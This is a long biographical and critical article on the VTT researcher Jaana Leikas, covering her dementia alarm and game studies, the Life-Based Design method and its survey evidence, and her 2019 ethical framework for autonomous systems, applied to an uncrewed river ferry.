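# Jaana Leikas: from human-technology interaction research to AI ethics at VTT

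## Education, posts and collaborators

Jaana Leikas is a principal scientist at VTT Technical Research Centre of Finland who has worked on technology for older people since the 1990s and, since about 2018, mainly on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). Leikas's main works are Life-Based Design, a method that studies people's lives before deciding what technology to build, and a 2019 ethical framework for autonomous systems. Leikas has managed ETAIROS, a Finnish research project on ethical AI in government, and chaired the Ethics Advisory Board of the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence (FCAI).

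VTT is a state-owned applied research company under Finland's Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment. According to its *Annual and sustainability report 2025* (2026), it has done research for more than 80 years and helps companies and society renew themselves through new technology. Its researchers therefore often work with outside partners, and Leikas's projects have involved a university hospital and a theme park, among others.

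Most of this work falls within human-technology interaction, the study of how people use technology and how to design it for them. The field grew out of research on computers and their users. In *Life-Based Design*, Leikas (2009) repeats K. Kuutti's short history of how views of the user changed, from a cog in a rational machine in the 1970s to a source of error in the 1980s, a social actor in the 1990s and now a consumer. Designers in the field have long relied mainly on usability, a measure of how effectively, efficiently and satisfactorily particular users can reach particular goals with a product in a particular setting.

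Gerontechnology is the research and design of technology for older people. The word tends to suggest aids for illness and disability, but Leikas argues that designers also have to serve fairly healthy older people with good computer skills, whose needs resemble everyone else's. She regards this group and the people who need such aids as entirely different markets.

The European Commission promotes responsible research and innovation, an approach to steering research while it is under way. Leikas explains its four parts in FCAI's *Navigating towards desirable AI*. Anticipation means working out the possible consequences of a project, including unintended ones. Reflexivity means examining the project's assumptions openly and with others. Inclusion means bringing the relevant people into the discussion early, and responsiveness means changing the research based on what is learned from the other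 three. Leikas concedes that ethical deliberation sometimes hampers innovation, because it can rule out an elegant idea that would do harm, but also sees it as a source of new ideas.

### Dementia alarms and floor-controlled games, 1994–2006

Leikas's publications go back at least to September 1994, when Leikas, Salo and Eloniemi presented *Technical aids in the care of dementia* at an Alzheimer's Disease International conference in Edinburgh. Leikas's work on older users came before the work on computer games, which is easier to trace. The csauthors bibliography, which covers computer science, lists at least 19 papers by Leikas, starting with a paper on a game in 2000.

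The dementia research was a three-year project by VTT Information Technology and the Alzheimer Federation in Finland. *Security Alarm System supports Independent Living of Demented Persons* (Leikas, 1997) describes its main trial. The researchers installed an alarm system in the homes of five people with mild or moderate dementia and followed each home for six months. Detectors reacted to smoke, heat, a fall, a long period without movement, or the person going out at an unusual hour. They sent a radio signal to a safety telephone without the person having to press anything. The telephone called a relative, a home care worker or a service centre, then opened a loudspeaker line into the home.

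Leikas reported that the system worked reliably and reduced dangerous situations. The trial covered only five homes and the article gives no count of incidents, so the size of the reduction is hard to judge. The manufacturers had designed mostly for people with normal memory, and at first the small lights on the detectors and the sounds of the telephone made some residents anxious. Leikas concluded that new devices for people with dementia should look and work like the ones they used before their memory began to fail. Relatives and home care workers all found that the system eased their burden, but Leikas questioned whether an elderly relative was the right person to receive the alarms. Leikas, Salo and Poramo (1996) had already presented the system at a gerontechnology conference in Helsinki, and they published a peer-reviewed chapter about it in 1998.

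At a workshop in Glasgow in August 2000, Leikas, Väätänen and Räty presented *Virtual Space Computer Games with a Floor Sensor Control*, a paper on Lumetila, a room in which players control a computer game by moving around on the floor. VTT's partners were the media company Cube, Nokia Research Center, the Särkänniemi theme park in Tampere and the University of Lapland. The national technology agency Tekes paid part of the cost.

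The team followed human-centred design, an approach laid down in an international standard, ISO 13407. Designers work out who will use a product and where, draw up requirements, make a version, try it on users and then revise it, as many times as they need. In Lumetila this went roughly as follows:

- The team surveyed existing games, art installations and amusement parks for ways of using a room or a body as a controller, and looked into ergonomics, safety and usability.
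- It wrote fictional scenarios of people playing and chose one in which the players steer by shifting position as a group.
- It turned the scenario into a storyboard. Twenty schoolchildren went through this with the team and gave their opinions of the plot and characters. Nineteen families read it over the internet and answered questions about the same things and about their interest in computer games.
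- It revised the storyboard and tested the floor itself with a simple game, LumePong.

LumePong was a version of Pong, the 1970s table-tennis video game. Pressure sensors in the floor registered where the player stood, so a step forward moved the bat up the screen and a step back moved it down. *Novel User Interfaces for the Future* (Räty, 2001) describes the full game that followed, Nautilus, in which five to eight players steered a submarine to a shipwreck to free a trapped dolphin. The submarine turned right when the group moved right, sped up when they moved towards the front of the room, and slowed down and then reversed when they moved back. The players wore no gloves or goggles, and the designers thought this would help them act as a team.

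Leikas and colleagues, who were the designers themselves, judged that the method had worked, but the paper contains no figures from the LumePong tests. It also shows that children and families could change the story but were not asked about the project's initial decision to build a game controlled from the floor. In later doctoral research, Leikas made the same criticism of human-centred design in general.

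The next studies used mobile phones instead of the floor. Leikas co-wrote a 2005 paper on multiplayer phone games with a public screen. In *Multi-user mobile applications and a public display*, Leikas, Strömberg, Ikonen and colleagues (2006) used a game of this kind to study how strangers and friends might interact through a shared service. Players joined with their own phones and saw their activity on a common display. The researchers used the players' experiences to derive three conditions for social interaction in such a game: context, communication and identification. They then considered how these conditions might apply to services other than games.

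### The doctorate and the Jyväskylä title

By 2007 Leikas was again focusing on older people, and published that year on the "idea movement", in which VTT asked older people around Finland what they would like to do with a mobile phone. Leikas later reported in *Taking your memory-filled home with you when moving to sheltered housing?* that 750 participants had contributed more than 4,500 ideas.

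The University of Jyväskylä awarded Leikas a doctorate in cognitive science on 16 September 2009, according to VTT's profile. The thesis, *Life-Based Design*, sets out the design method of that name, with older people as the main example. The university's library record lists a summary and twelve separately printed articles, a common thesis format in Finland. VTT published a book version in December 2009.

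The public record does not show the subject of the MSc listed for Leikas in a 2008 journal article, the university that awarded it, or the year Leikas joined VTT. The January 1997 article already carries a VTT address. The catalogue entries for the thesis do not name a supervisor, and the university's archive restricts the full text to a library workstation. Pertti Saariluoma, a professor of cognitive science at Jyväskylä, is an obvious candidate because he published two papers with Leikas in 2008, but those papers do not establish that he supervised the thesis.

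Since 28 September 2011, Leikas has held a title at Jyväskylä that VTT translates as "associate professor" and FCAI as "adjunct professor". Both almost certainly translate the Finnish *dosentti*, or docent. Finnish universities grant this title to scholars who apply for it and have shown thorough knowledge of a field, independent research beyond the doctorate and the ability to teach. It is a qualification, and docents often earn their living elsewhere, as Leikas does at VTT. "Adjunct professor" is the less misleading translation, since an associate professor in most English-speaking countries holds a salaried university post.

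Leikas was a principal scientist at VTT by 2016, according to the publisher of a joint book. In 2017 Leikas edited a volume of VTT's Research Highlights, a series that summarises results for customers and decision-makers. In an article on memory disorders for the same series, Sachinopoulou, Leikas and colleagues argued that evaluators should assess a technology before, during and after its use, and should consider the quality of life of users and relatives and the job satisfaction of care staff as well as the cost. The 1997 article had already covered both the person with dementia and the relative at the other end of the telephone.

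### Collaborators

Saariluoma has been Leikas's most constant co-author from outside VTT, and brought psychology to the partnership. Leikas and Saariluoma (2008) set out their approach in *'Worth' and mental contents in designing for ageing citizens' form of life*. They call it user psychology, meaning research on what users think, feel and want while using a technology. It explains people's behaviour by the content of their mental representations, that is, by what they take a device to be and what they believe it is good for. They thought this more exact than designers' usual talk of "user needs", which they considered too general to explain why people want one product and ignore another. Their later joint papers, from 2019 and 2020, are about the ethics of intelligent systems.

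José Cañas, a psychologist at the University of Granada, works on cognitive ergonomics, the fit between tools and the mental work people do with them. Saariluoma, Cañas and Leikas wrote *Designing for Life* (2016), a book on the psychology and design of technology. Leikas and Saariluoma already had a connection with Granada, having published a paper in 2008 in workshop proceedings from the university's Cognitive Ergonomics Group.

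Rebekah Rousi brought Leikas's design method into teaching. In 2015, she and Leikas proposed it in *Life-based design as an extension of problem-based learning* as a tool for courses in which students learn by working on an open problem. Rousi was then supervising cognitive science students at Jyväskylä, including Paananen (2015), whose master's thesis was about safety technology for people in the early stages of memory disorder. In January 2025, Rousi, Leikas, Saariluoma and Hannu Vilpponen published a paper on ethics in the design of AI for older people.

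Leikas's closest collaborations within VTT date from the turn to AI. The dblp bibliography lists a 2019 paper by Mika Nieminen, Nadezhda Gotcheva, Leikas and Raija Koivisto on the challenges of ethical AI in governing society, which is also the subject of ETAIROS. Koivisto and Gotcheva also wrote the 2019 ethical framework with Leikas. Nieminen and Leikas have worked together more on organisations, and wrote a 2025 article with M. Lanne on the tensions that arise when an organisation tries to introduce socially sustainable AI. Anton Sigfrids worked on ETAIROS, co-wrote a 2020 paper on ethics and responsibility in the market for older consumers, and is on two of Leikas's current project teams.

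### Honours, public roles and current projects

In 2020 Leikas became a Knight of the Order of the White Rose of Finland, one of the country's three state orders. VTT classes this as a career honour. From 2023 to 2025 Leikas sat on a Ministry of Finance working group that VTT calls the Life Event Digitization and Automatization group. In Finnish administration, a life event is a change, such as moving house or losing a job, that requires a person to deal with several public services at once. In November 2023 Leikas was the opponent, the scholar who questions the candidate in public, at a doctoral defence at the University of Oulu.

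VTT's profile of Leikas lists four projects that have not yet ended. DistriMuSe, an EU project, develops multi-sensor systems for human safety and health and runs until April 2027. A project on the future of software engineering, with funding from Business Finland, runs until May 2027. AIDEMOC, on AI in support of democracy, runs until November 2027. Leikas participates in these three and is principal investigator at VTT for the fourth and longest, The Future of Care Work (CAREFUTURE), which started on 1 October 2025 and is due to end on 30 September 2031.

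CAREFUTURE deals with Finland's shortage of care workers. The Finnish Institute of Occupational Health leads it, and the partners are VTT, the Finnish Institute for Health and Welfare, the University of Jyväskylä and Tampere University of Applied Sciences. The Strategic Research Council, a public funder, made its funding decision on 8 September 2025. Research.fi, the national research database, lists grants totalling about €2.9 million for 2025–2028, including €634,688 for VTT. A second funding period is to cover the remaining three years.

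The researchers want to compare improvements to care work that employees and citizens devise locally with changes that come from above through policy, management or AI. According to the institute's *About the project*, they will follow a group of nursing students into working life to find out what keeps them in the profession or drives them out. They will also study workplaces that are good at producing new ideas and run a national competition for such ideas. VTT announced an awards gala for autumn 2026, after which the best entries would join the project's development network. According to VTT, the project also covers which AI and digital tools can help in a socially and ethically sustainable way. The institute announced in *The Future of Care Work (CAREFUTURE)* that the partners plan an ethical framework for critical self-evaluation for this purpose.

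## Designing technology from older people's lives

In the 2009 thesis, Leikas argues that human-centred design begins too late. The process in ISO 13407 starts once someone has decided to build a particular product, as happened with Lumetila. Designers then study what people need from that product, but the process doesn't require them to find out whether people need it at all. In Leikas's view, the user in such a project is a test object for a technology the developers already want to launch.

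Leikas still wants designers to test usability, but she objects that a product can do well in the tests and not fit into anyone's life. Testers also tend to focus on a person's first use of a device, so they miss what happens over the following months. One example in the thesis is paying by card. The customer has to insert the card correctly, remember a code, press small buttons and read a small screen while a queue forms behind. A designer who follows the standard could enlarge the buttons and text, but would have no particular reason to ask how older people like to shop and pay.

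Other researchers were developing similar approaches. Gilbert Cockton's worth-centred development, for instance, starts from what people find worthwhile. Leikas considered it one of the most promising approaches, but thought designers who look only at what people value can overlook the circumstances that stop people from using a product.

### The survey of 2006–2007

Before the thesis was complete, Leikas and Saariluoma tried to find out which parts of life older people wanted technology for. In 2006 and 2007, they gave questionnaires to retired people at workshops around Finland. The participants were 155 men and 261 women aged between 50 and 89. They rated how important 16 areas of life were for the development of new products and services, and how important 15 product qualities were.

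The published scale is almost certainly reversed. According to the method section, 5 means "very important" and 1 "not at all important". But Leikas and Saariluoma call well-being and health one of the most valued areas, and its average is 1.2, the lowest in the table. The results make sense only if 1 means "very important", and the scores below follow that reading. A smaller error is that the table lists 425 answers about well-being and health, nine more than the number of men and women combined.

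Activities of daily living, such as washing and dressing, ranked next after well-being and health, tied with contact with friends and relatives at 1.5. Summer house activities came last at 3.0, which surprised Leikas and Saariluoma because summer houses are common in Finland. Television and civic activities scored 2.8. The most important product qualities were reliability and ease of learning, both at 1.3, followed by ease of use, privacy and safety at 1.4. People cared least about social esteem (2.9) and a product's looks and image (2.6).

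Leikas and Saariluoma then used factor analysis, a statistical technique that groups questions that people tend to answer similarly. They found four groups, or factors, among the areas of life and four among the product qualities.

| Set | Factor | Main questions in it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of life | Everyday activities | Household, daily living, shopping, errands, health, fitness | 1.66 |
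| Areas of life | Social life | Civic activities, learning, friends and relatives | 2.27 |
| Areas of life | Private hobbies | Hobbies, culture, television | 2.43 |
| Areas of life | Travelling | Travelling | 2.77 |
| Product qualities | Purchasable worth | Affordability | 1.59 |
| Product qualities | Operational worth | Power to decide, reliability, social networks | 1.70 |
| Product qualities | Efficacy worth | Efficiency, guidance and training | 1.82 |
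| Product qualities | Social worth | Social esteem, looks, entertainment, financial benefit | 2.45 |

They concluded that purchasable worth mattered most to older people. But this factor is based on a single question, about affordability, which came only sixth among the 15 qualities. The factor ranks first because ease of learning, ease of use, privacy and safety all scored better but did not fit into any factor. The conclusion that training matters more than ease of use is also weak. It is based on a 0.1-point difference between ease of learning and ease of use, while the separate question on guidance and training scored only 1.8.

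Leikas and Saariluoma used the survey mainly to see whether the qualities people want in a product are linked to the way they live. They compared each factor in one set with each factor in the other and reported a clear association. All sixteen correlations were positive, ranging from 0.03 to 0.41, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. The strongest was between everyday activities and social worth. Positive correlations throughout would also be expected if some people tick "very important" more readily than others.

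A workshop sample cannot show how common these views were among older Finns. People who attend a workshop are able to leave home and willing to give up the time, so the survey probably missed many of those with poor health or no interest in technology. *Co-designing a solution against late-life loneliness with older adults* treats this bias as common in design workshops. For that study, the researchers instead sought responses through a regional newspaper with 134,000 readers, but received only 77.

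The Finnish survey also had no younger group for comparison, so it cannot show that a preference for reliable products is related to age. Its averages combine people who could be almost forty years apart in age. In a 2001 European survey that Leikas cites in the thesis, 57% of people aged 50–59 had a computer at home, compared with 16% of those aged 80 or over.

Leikas and Saariluoma also caution that the answers show how people see their lives and technology, and that people may have given entertainment and social networking low scores because they did not know what new technology could offer in those areas.

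### From a form of life to a product

A questionnaire can rank areas of life, but designers also need to know what people do in them. Life-Based Design therefore adds a study of people's lives before the usual design process. It describes those lives as forms of life, a term from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. He used it in only a few remarks, and scholars disagree about whether he meant one form of life common to all humans or many. Leikas sets that dispute aside and keeps only the idea that people who share a form of life follow the same rules. These rules can be laws, habits such as the Saturday sauna, or manners that people follow without noticing. A form of life can be as broad as retirement or as narrow as playing draughts in a club, and everyone takes part in several.

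Leikas admits that the concept of a "form of life" is elusive but regards this as its strength, because designers can use it to understand very different lives. However, they have no clear way to tell whether they have chosen the right form of life or described it fully.

Designers first describe the form of life by its actions, facts and values. Actions are what people regularly do. Summer house owners, for example, pack the car, heat the cottage, go fishing and have a sauna. Facts are the biological, psychological and social conditions behind those actions. A teenager and a pensioner touring Europe both follow the rules of travelling, but the teenager can sleep on the floor of a train, while the pensioner needs a proper bed and can more often afford one. Values explain what people are trying to achieve and which actions they put first. Designers gather this information from existing research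 and from interviews, workshops or observation. They then select the parts that bear on the problem, which Leikas calls design-relevant attributes.

Next they decide which actions technology could support. Leikas gives the example of a dog owner. Walking the dog is a regular part of that form of life, and it hardly calls for technology. But if the dog keeps barking when it is alone in a flat, the owner might try a collar that responds to barking with an unpleasant spray of lemon. Stopping the barking is then a technology-supported action. Leikas describes such actions under four headings, which for the dog owner would be roughly as follows:

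- **Action and goal:** stopping the dog from barking, so that the flat stays quiet.
- **Agent:** the owner, with whatever skills and values affect the choice of a device.
- **Context:** a flat in an apartment block while the owner is out.
- **Possible technology:** a collar that reacts to barking.

In a 2010 article, Leikas and Saariluoma called the conversion of ordinary actions into technology-supported ones the crucial innovative step. The method can also go wrong at this step. If a dog barks because its owner works long hours, a dog-sitter might help more than a collar, but the four headings have no place for that option.

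The thesis's longest example is an electronic notice board on a refrigerator door for lonely older people with memory disorders, who need to remember errands and appointments and to keep in touch with friends and relatives. Under "agent", Leikas lists poor sight and hearing, weak computer skills and a wish to avoid isolation. The context includes noisy places, sunshine and the outdoors. She suggests a portable device with voice recognition and a flashing light or other alarm. The method affects the design here, since a board on a refrigerator is no use outdoors. However, Leikas introduces the board before describing the people who would use it, which is the order she objects to in human-centred design.

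The designers then divide the task into smaller problems and compare solutions. On a shopping site, for example, they must work out how customers will find a product and pay for it. They may have several ideas for where to put the card payment fields, but can use only one. They choose by going back to the attributes, and may drop an idea because it is harder to use or less ethical than another.

Finally, the team turns the accepted technology-supported actions into design requirements. Leikas warns that someone else will have to fill any gaps they leave, often a programmer who knows nothing about the users' lives. After that, the project follows ordinary human-centred design, with prototypes and user tests, but the team keeps checking the results against the attributes from the first stage.

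### Ethics in the thesis

Almost a decade before turning to AI, Leikas wrote at length about ethics in the thesis. In a section on ethical design, Leikas argues that designers settle moral questions whether or not they notice them, so they should do it deliberately. Even when they enlarge the text in an application, they can ask who will benefit and who might be worse off. They need to consider their own moral rules and those of the people they design for, because both affect the product. Leikas draws on the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, who feared that technology was developing by a logic of its own and that people no longer asked clearly enough what justified it.

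Another section deals with value sensitive design, an approach by Batya Friedman, Peter Kahn and Alan Borning in which designers try to build moral values such as privacy, trust and autonomy into a technology from the start. They also consider people who are affected by a system but never use it, such as those named in court records that lawyers and judges look up online. Leikas finds the approach valuable but too focused on how people develop and use systems, and argues that designers cannot learn how people live from values alone. The first criticism seems unfair, given the court example. The second is stronger, and explains why Life-Based Design treats facts and values separately.

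The last chapter covers more practical conflicts, several of which reappear in the 2019 framework. Leikas defines autonomy as the ability to decide how to live day to day by one's own rules. The relatives of a person with a memory disorder may have to choose between a monitoring system at home and a nursing home. For such systems, Leikas repeats privacy conditions listed by Päivi Topo and colleagues. Developers should collect only essential information, explain what they keep and for how long, and ask permission before using it for anything else. The person should be able to check the information and easily withdraw consent. These conditions are hard to meet when the person cannot follow or remember the explanation, and Leikas acknowledges that an impaired memory can make it hard to judge what is best for oneself.

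The automatic loudspeaker line in the 1990s alarm system raised the same problem. Officials criticised the system as cold and impersonal. The researchers thought the extra safety far outweighed the partial loss of privacy, and pointed out that people lose far more privacy in an institution. The thesis does not report whether the residents agreed.

Leikas also discusses how shops sell technology to older people. Older customers often trust the salesperson on technical matters and cannot always explain exactly what they need, so a seller can persuade them to buy something useless. Leikas wants sellers to take their time, use language the customer understands and mention any running costs.

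The thesis also defends people who choose to have nothing to do with new technology. Refusing it became harder as services moved online. In *Life-based design to ensure that technology is fit for life*, Leikas and Ikonen (2013) wrote that nearly all public services use information technology and that people cannot take full part in society without it.

### Loneliness, solitude and the 2016 book

Leikas and colleagues later reorganised the method into four phases, which appear in *A Methodological Model for Life-Based Design*: form-of-life analysis, concept design, fit-for-life design and innovation design. The first two cover most of the steps in the thesis. *Designing Technology for Positive Solitude* (Saariluoma, Heinilä and colleagues, 2024) explains that in the third phase designers check whether their idea would improve people's lives, which includes an ethical evaluation. In the fourth,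 they plan how to get the product into use, including teaching and marketing. The main change from 2009 is that ethical evaluation is now a fixed part of the process.

The 2016 book *Designing for Life* presents the approach as a general way of developing technology, and older people are no longer the main example. In it, Saariluoma and colleagues distinguish between explaining a technology and justifying it. A developer can explain most ideas by pointing to some human need, but can justify a product only if it contributes to a good life. This test is stricter than the one in the dog example, where the collar meets a need but might not improve life for everyone involved, including the dog.

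Leikas, Saariluoma and colleagues applied the method to loneliness in 2012 in *Life-based design to combat loneliness among older people*. They started from psychological research and distinguished social isolation, which a researcher can measure by counting contacts, from loneliness, which is a feeling. Lonely people tend to distrust others and expect rejection, and then behave in ways that make rejection more likely. General social media services do not help with these habits, so the team proposed an online service for lonely older people. It would offer chats, shared memoirs and photographs, short videos on communication and feelings, information about events, and a way to search for friends. To make the service easier to use, they suggested limiting the number of steps and using icons that would remind users of older technology.

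Some of the team's own evidence counts against the idea. They report that lonely people are often connected to other lonely people and find it harder to escape loneliness without additional help. A service for lonely people would bring them together, so its success would depend heavily on the videos and events. The name could also put people off, because Leikas warned in the thesis that older people reject products they find stigmatising. The team did not report building or testing the service. The abstract of *Life-Based Design Against Loneliness Among Older People* mentions focus groups with different age groups, but the article gives no results from them.

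The solitude project studied people who want to be left alone for a while. Saariluoma and colleagues published the study in 2024, but the research seems to be about ten years older, since the text cites nothing later than 2013. They collected stories about solitude from 29 people, most of them with an academic education. The participants were aged 20 to 55, so this was not a study of older people. They most often looked for solitude in nature. Others stayed at home, listened to music or visited a museum, and a few found it on a bus as long as nobody spoke to them. Only a couple mentioned using virtual technology or internet services.

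The team nevertheless designed a smartphone service, the Bazaar of Solitude. A user would press an icon and choose a kind of solitude, such as music, meditation or time in the wilderness. The phone could let through calls from a spouse but hold back those from the office, and a virtual assistant could reply to others on the user's behalf. To do this well, the service would have to monitor the user's location, social contacts and possibly mood. Such monitoring calls for a careful look at privacy, but the paper recommends an ethical evaluation without carrying one out.

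The project also weakens the claim in Leikas's 2009 thesis that creativity in Life-Based Design comes from accurate analysis of what people do rather than from loose intuition. Saariluoma and colleagues describe an "innovative leap" between the facts of people's lives and a technical solution. That leap was long here, because most of the stories were about managing without technology.

### Evidence that the method works

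Neither the thesis nor the loneliness and solitude papers compare Life-Based Design with another method. A fair comparison would give two teams the same brief and budget, have one start from a form of life and the other from ISO 13407, and follow the people who used their products. It would have to run for a long time because, as Leikas notes in the thesis, short user studies can measure usability and acceptance but cannot show how a product affects the quality of everyday life.

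The available arguments are indirect. Leikas and colleagues point to WAP, an early system for using internet services on mobile phones, which they say failed because its developers started from the technology. But they chose this case after it had failed, and did not look at successful products that also started from the technology. Saariluoma and colleagues conclude that their method produces ideas for services quickly, but they did not time another method or find out whether anyone wanted the service. The thesis also cites evidence that involving users early makes development cheaper and faster. This evidence supports human-centred design just as much, because its designers are also supposed to involve users early.

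There is also little evidence on the rival methods, at least for loneliness. *A scoping review on human centered design approaches and considerations* examined 98 papers on technology for loneliness and social isolation among older adults and found only 12 studies that used human-centred or user-centred design. The reviewers criticised how these studies chose their participants and reported their methods, but praised them for involving users throughout and for testing technology in the field, which the loneliness and solitude projects did not do.

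Leikas observes that full human-centred design already seems too slow and expensive for most companies as standard practice. Life-Based Design adds a research phase before it and calls for a team from several disciplines, trained in the method. A company could recover the added cost if the research stopped it from developing something nobody wanted. However, the notice board, the loneliness service and the Bazaar of Solitude all ended as proposals for new technology, so there is no example yet of the method leading designers to build nothing.

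## An ethical framework for autonomous systems

*Ethical artificial intelligence as a competitive advantage*, an undated VTT blog post by Leikas and Nieminen, is one of Leikas's earliest pieces on AI and draws its argument from technology for older people. The post most likely dates from 2018. It cites a Finnish broadcast of 28 March 2018, so it cannot be older than that, and it describes the EU's Horizon 2020 research programme, which ended in 2020, as ongoing. The only other news item it dates is from September 2017.

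Leikas and Nieminen argue that a company can gain a competitive advantage by developing AI responsibly. Their main evidence is Responsible Industry, a European project on responsible research and innovation in companies. The project dealt with technology for ageing people. Health and social care is heavily regulated and raises many ethical questions, which companies in that market have to be able to answer. The project's lessons were that companies should fit products to users' needs, involve everyone with a stake in them, treat people equally and openly, and anticipate the effects. Leikas and Nieminen think AI companies could do the same.

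They also explain why AI might need more care than earlier technologies. Following Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of MIT, they point out that a system is only as good as its programming and data. It can also be so complex that nobody understands how it reached a decision, which makes faults hard to correct. They note that pressure to care for more older people at home is drawing attention to new monitoring technology, and ask how much monitoring is acceptable. Leikas had faced that question in the alarm trial of the 1990s.

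It is unclear whether Leikas worked on Responsible Industry. The post mentions only "VTT's researchers", and three other people edited the project's 2015 executive brief.

The evidence for a competitive advantage is thin. Leikas and Nieminen write that the project provided tangible evidence, but they name no company that gained from it and give no figures for any gains. The only example for which they give a sum is the Volkswagen emissions scandal, which they say cost the company a €16 billion fine. That example does not show that a careful company earns more than an average one. VTT also has a commercial interest in the argument. In *Ethics and future AI*, it advertises help for customers who want to turn ethical AI into a competitive advantage.

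### Whom a driverless car may run over

In *The ethics of AI*, a post of 16 January 2019, Leikas called it absurd to ask whom a driverless car may run over, because the answer is "of course, nobody". Leikas thought people too easily go looking for ethical problems with AI when they should be asking how it could improve life. For Leikas, the questions that matter are whether citizens are safe and trust their society, whether everyone can get services and be heard, and whether a decision can be justified in terms of human dignity, welfare and sustainability. In the thesis, Leikas had made much the same complaint about designers who start with a product.

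In the post, Leikas also criticises hype, drawing on Federica Lucivero's 2016 book about the ethical assessment of new technologies. According to Lucivero, an expert's casual remark about what AI will do can influence where governments and businesses invest and what scientists study. The prediction then either fulfils itself or raises expectations too high.

Leikas also warns that people use words such as "autonomy" for different things. Engineers call a car or ship autonomous if it acts on what it has learned, without moral responsibility. Philosophers use autonomy to mean acting on one's own values and being responsible for the result. In technology for older people, it means that they decide for themselves what to buy and use. In the framework of March 2019, the systems are autonomous in the engineer's sense, and autonomy is also one of the human values they might threaten.

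Harming nobody is a sensible goal, but a car that cannot stop in time will still brake, swerve or carry straight on, and its developers will have influenced which. If they refuse to discuss the case, they leave the outcome to whatever the software happens to do. That would go against Leikas's advice in the thesis to settle moral questions deliberately. Raija Koivisto, who co-wrote the framework, had already asked whom or what an autonomous car should put first, and on what grounds, in Platform Value Now's *Ethics in the platform economy*, written before the EU's data protection rules took effect in May 2018. *Ethical autonomous vehicles*, a Finnish master's thesis (Saarinen, 2024), places crash algorithms and the distribution of harm at the centre of recent work on the ethics of such cars.

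Leikas's argument about proportion is stronger. Developers and cities can prevent many of these dilemmas by deciding how fast cars go near a school, or whether they drive there at all, and a debate that starts a second before the crash leaves those decisions out. Gotcheva (2019), the third co-author, repeated Leikas's point more mildly in *AI Ethics as Phoenix* with the phrase "the wrong question". That is still too strong, because a developer has to decide both how to prevent these dilemmas and what the car should do when one occurs.

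### The values and the three steps

In *Ethical Framework for Designing Autonomous Intelligent Systems*, Leikas, Koivisto and Gotcheva (2019) give design teams a way to discuss ethical issues before they build anything. They use the term "autonomous intelligent system" for one that uses AI to act with little or no direct human control. The article developed a chapter they had written for a VTT guide in 2018. VTT's record gives its publication date as 13 March 2019, less than six weeks after Koivisto, Leikas and colleagues (2019) published a study for the Finnish government on AI in public authorities.

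The framework has three steps, which Gotcheva later summarised in a talk:

1. The team identifies the ethical values at stake in the particular context.
2. It examines the design goals against those values.
3. It analyses the ethical issues that this comparison brings up.

The team should include people from several disciplines and go through the discussion more than once. To keep the discussion concrete, they write a scenario, a short account of who will use the system, where and how. Leikas had worked with scenarios since Lumetila, though the team there used them to choose a game. In this framework, scenarios help designers find out what might be wrong with an idea.

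For the first step, Leikas, Koivisto and Gotcheva compared six sets of principles, from value sensitive design to the draft guidelines of the European Commission's expert group on AI. The sets differ in length and emphasis. AI4People, a European initiative, has only five principles. The Asilomar principles, from a 2017 conference on beneficial AI, include avoiding an arms race. The article's own list has 14 values, which fall roughly into four groups.

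| Group | Values | What the team discusses |
|---|---|---|
| The individual | Integrity and dignity; autonomy; human control; privacy | Whether people keep their rights and choices, control their data and decide what to delegate |
| Answering for decisions | Responsibility; accountability; transparency; explicability | Who answers for an error, and whether anyone can find out and explain why it happened |
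| Technical soundness | Reliability; safety; security | Whether the system works well enough for its purpose and withstands attack |
| Society | Justice, equality, fairness and solidarity; sustainability; role of technology in society | Who has access and who benefits, how to limit misuse, and whether life improves |

Several of the values overlap. Explicability covers the need for accountability and transparency, which also have their own entries. Reliability includes keeping data from unauthorised people, which most readers would look for under privacy or security. The overlap does little harm if the list is only a prompt, and Leikas, Koivisto and Gotcheva call their notes on the values "tentative topics for discussion". A bigger difficulty is that the list does not rank the values. Leikas and her colleagues acknowledge that one society may stress equality and solidarity while another stresses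 individual freedom, but the list does not help a team whose members disagree in the same way.

For the third step they borrow three questions from Lucivero, which test the promises people make about a technology:

- How likely is the product to promote the values its developers expect it to promote?
- How desirable are those values for society?
- How likely is the technology to bring about a desirable result in practice?

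A home monitoring system shows why a team needs all three. It might promote safety by detecting falls reliably. But society might value an older person's privacy more than safety, or the municipality might use the system as a reason to cut home visits, leaving the person lonelier.

### A ferry without a crew

The article's example is a battery-powered ferry, part of a city's public transport, that carries up to 100 passengers across a river in 20 minutes. Barriers, signs and voice announcements direct people on board. The ferry then closes its ramp, decides whether the weather and its own systems allow it to leave, plans a route around other boats and docks on the far side. An operator in an onshore control centre watches three such ferries at once and can intervene.

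The owner wants a frequent and reliable service, greater safety for passengers, and either lower costs or a crossing where a bridge is impossible. The scenario also lists people who never board, including those in other boats, bystanders on the shore and the owners of nearby cottages.

Such a vessel was technically realistic. According to Lloyd's List's *Finferries demonstrates world-first autonomous vessel*, the state-owned Finnish operator Finferries sent an autonomous ferry across waters south of Turku and ran the return leg by remote control from a centre 30 miles away.

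Three of the values show how a team might use the framework. The scenario and definitions come from the article, and the conclusions are one way of applying them.

Human control means that people choose whether and how to delegate decisions to the system. On the ferry they have delegated nearly everything, and the operator keeps only the power to step in. With three full ferries, one operator watches over as many as 300 people, and two emergencies at once would leave one ferry waiting for help. Assigning more ferries to each operator lowers costs but weakens human control. The team could require a second operator on call, or a ferry that can hold its position safely by itself. It would also have to plan for a lost connection, which leaves the operator with no control. *Emergency Response for Uncrewed MASS Passenger Ferries* (Costa, Bram and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated emergency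 on an uncrewed river ferry that included a lost connection, a person overboard, a fire and an evacuation.

Leikas, Koivisto and Gotcheva define safety as something people create every day through their decisions and actions. A crew helps create it by stopping a child from climbing the rail or putting out a small fire. Lucivero's first question is therefore hard to answer for the ferry, because its developers promise greater safety while removing people who provide some of it. Fewer collisions might or might not make up for the loss of the crew. The question about the driverless car also applies to the ferry. If a kayak crosses its path, an abrupt stop could throw standing passengers to the deck, so the developers have to decide beforehand how much risk to passengers is acceptable to spare the kayaker.

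Justice requires the service to be accessible to everyone, whatever their physical or mental impairments. Signs help deaf passengers and announcements help blind ones, but neither is much use to a wheelchair user on a snowy ramp or a person with a memory disorder who has boarded by mistake. A member of staff on each dock could help both, but paying them would use up part of the saving from having no crew. The framework gives the team no rule for settling this conflict between justice and one of the team's design goals.

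### Use of the framework by others

Leikas, Koivisto and Gotcheva called for tests of the framework in industry, but no company appears to have published one. A useful test would record what a design team had planned before discussing the 14 values and which requirements it changed as a result. Without that record, it would be hard to tell whether the discussion had affected the ferry's design.

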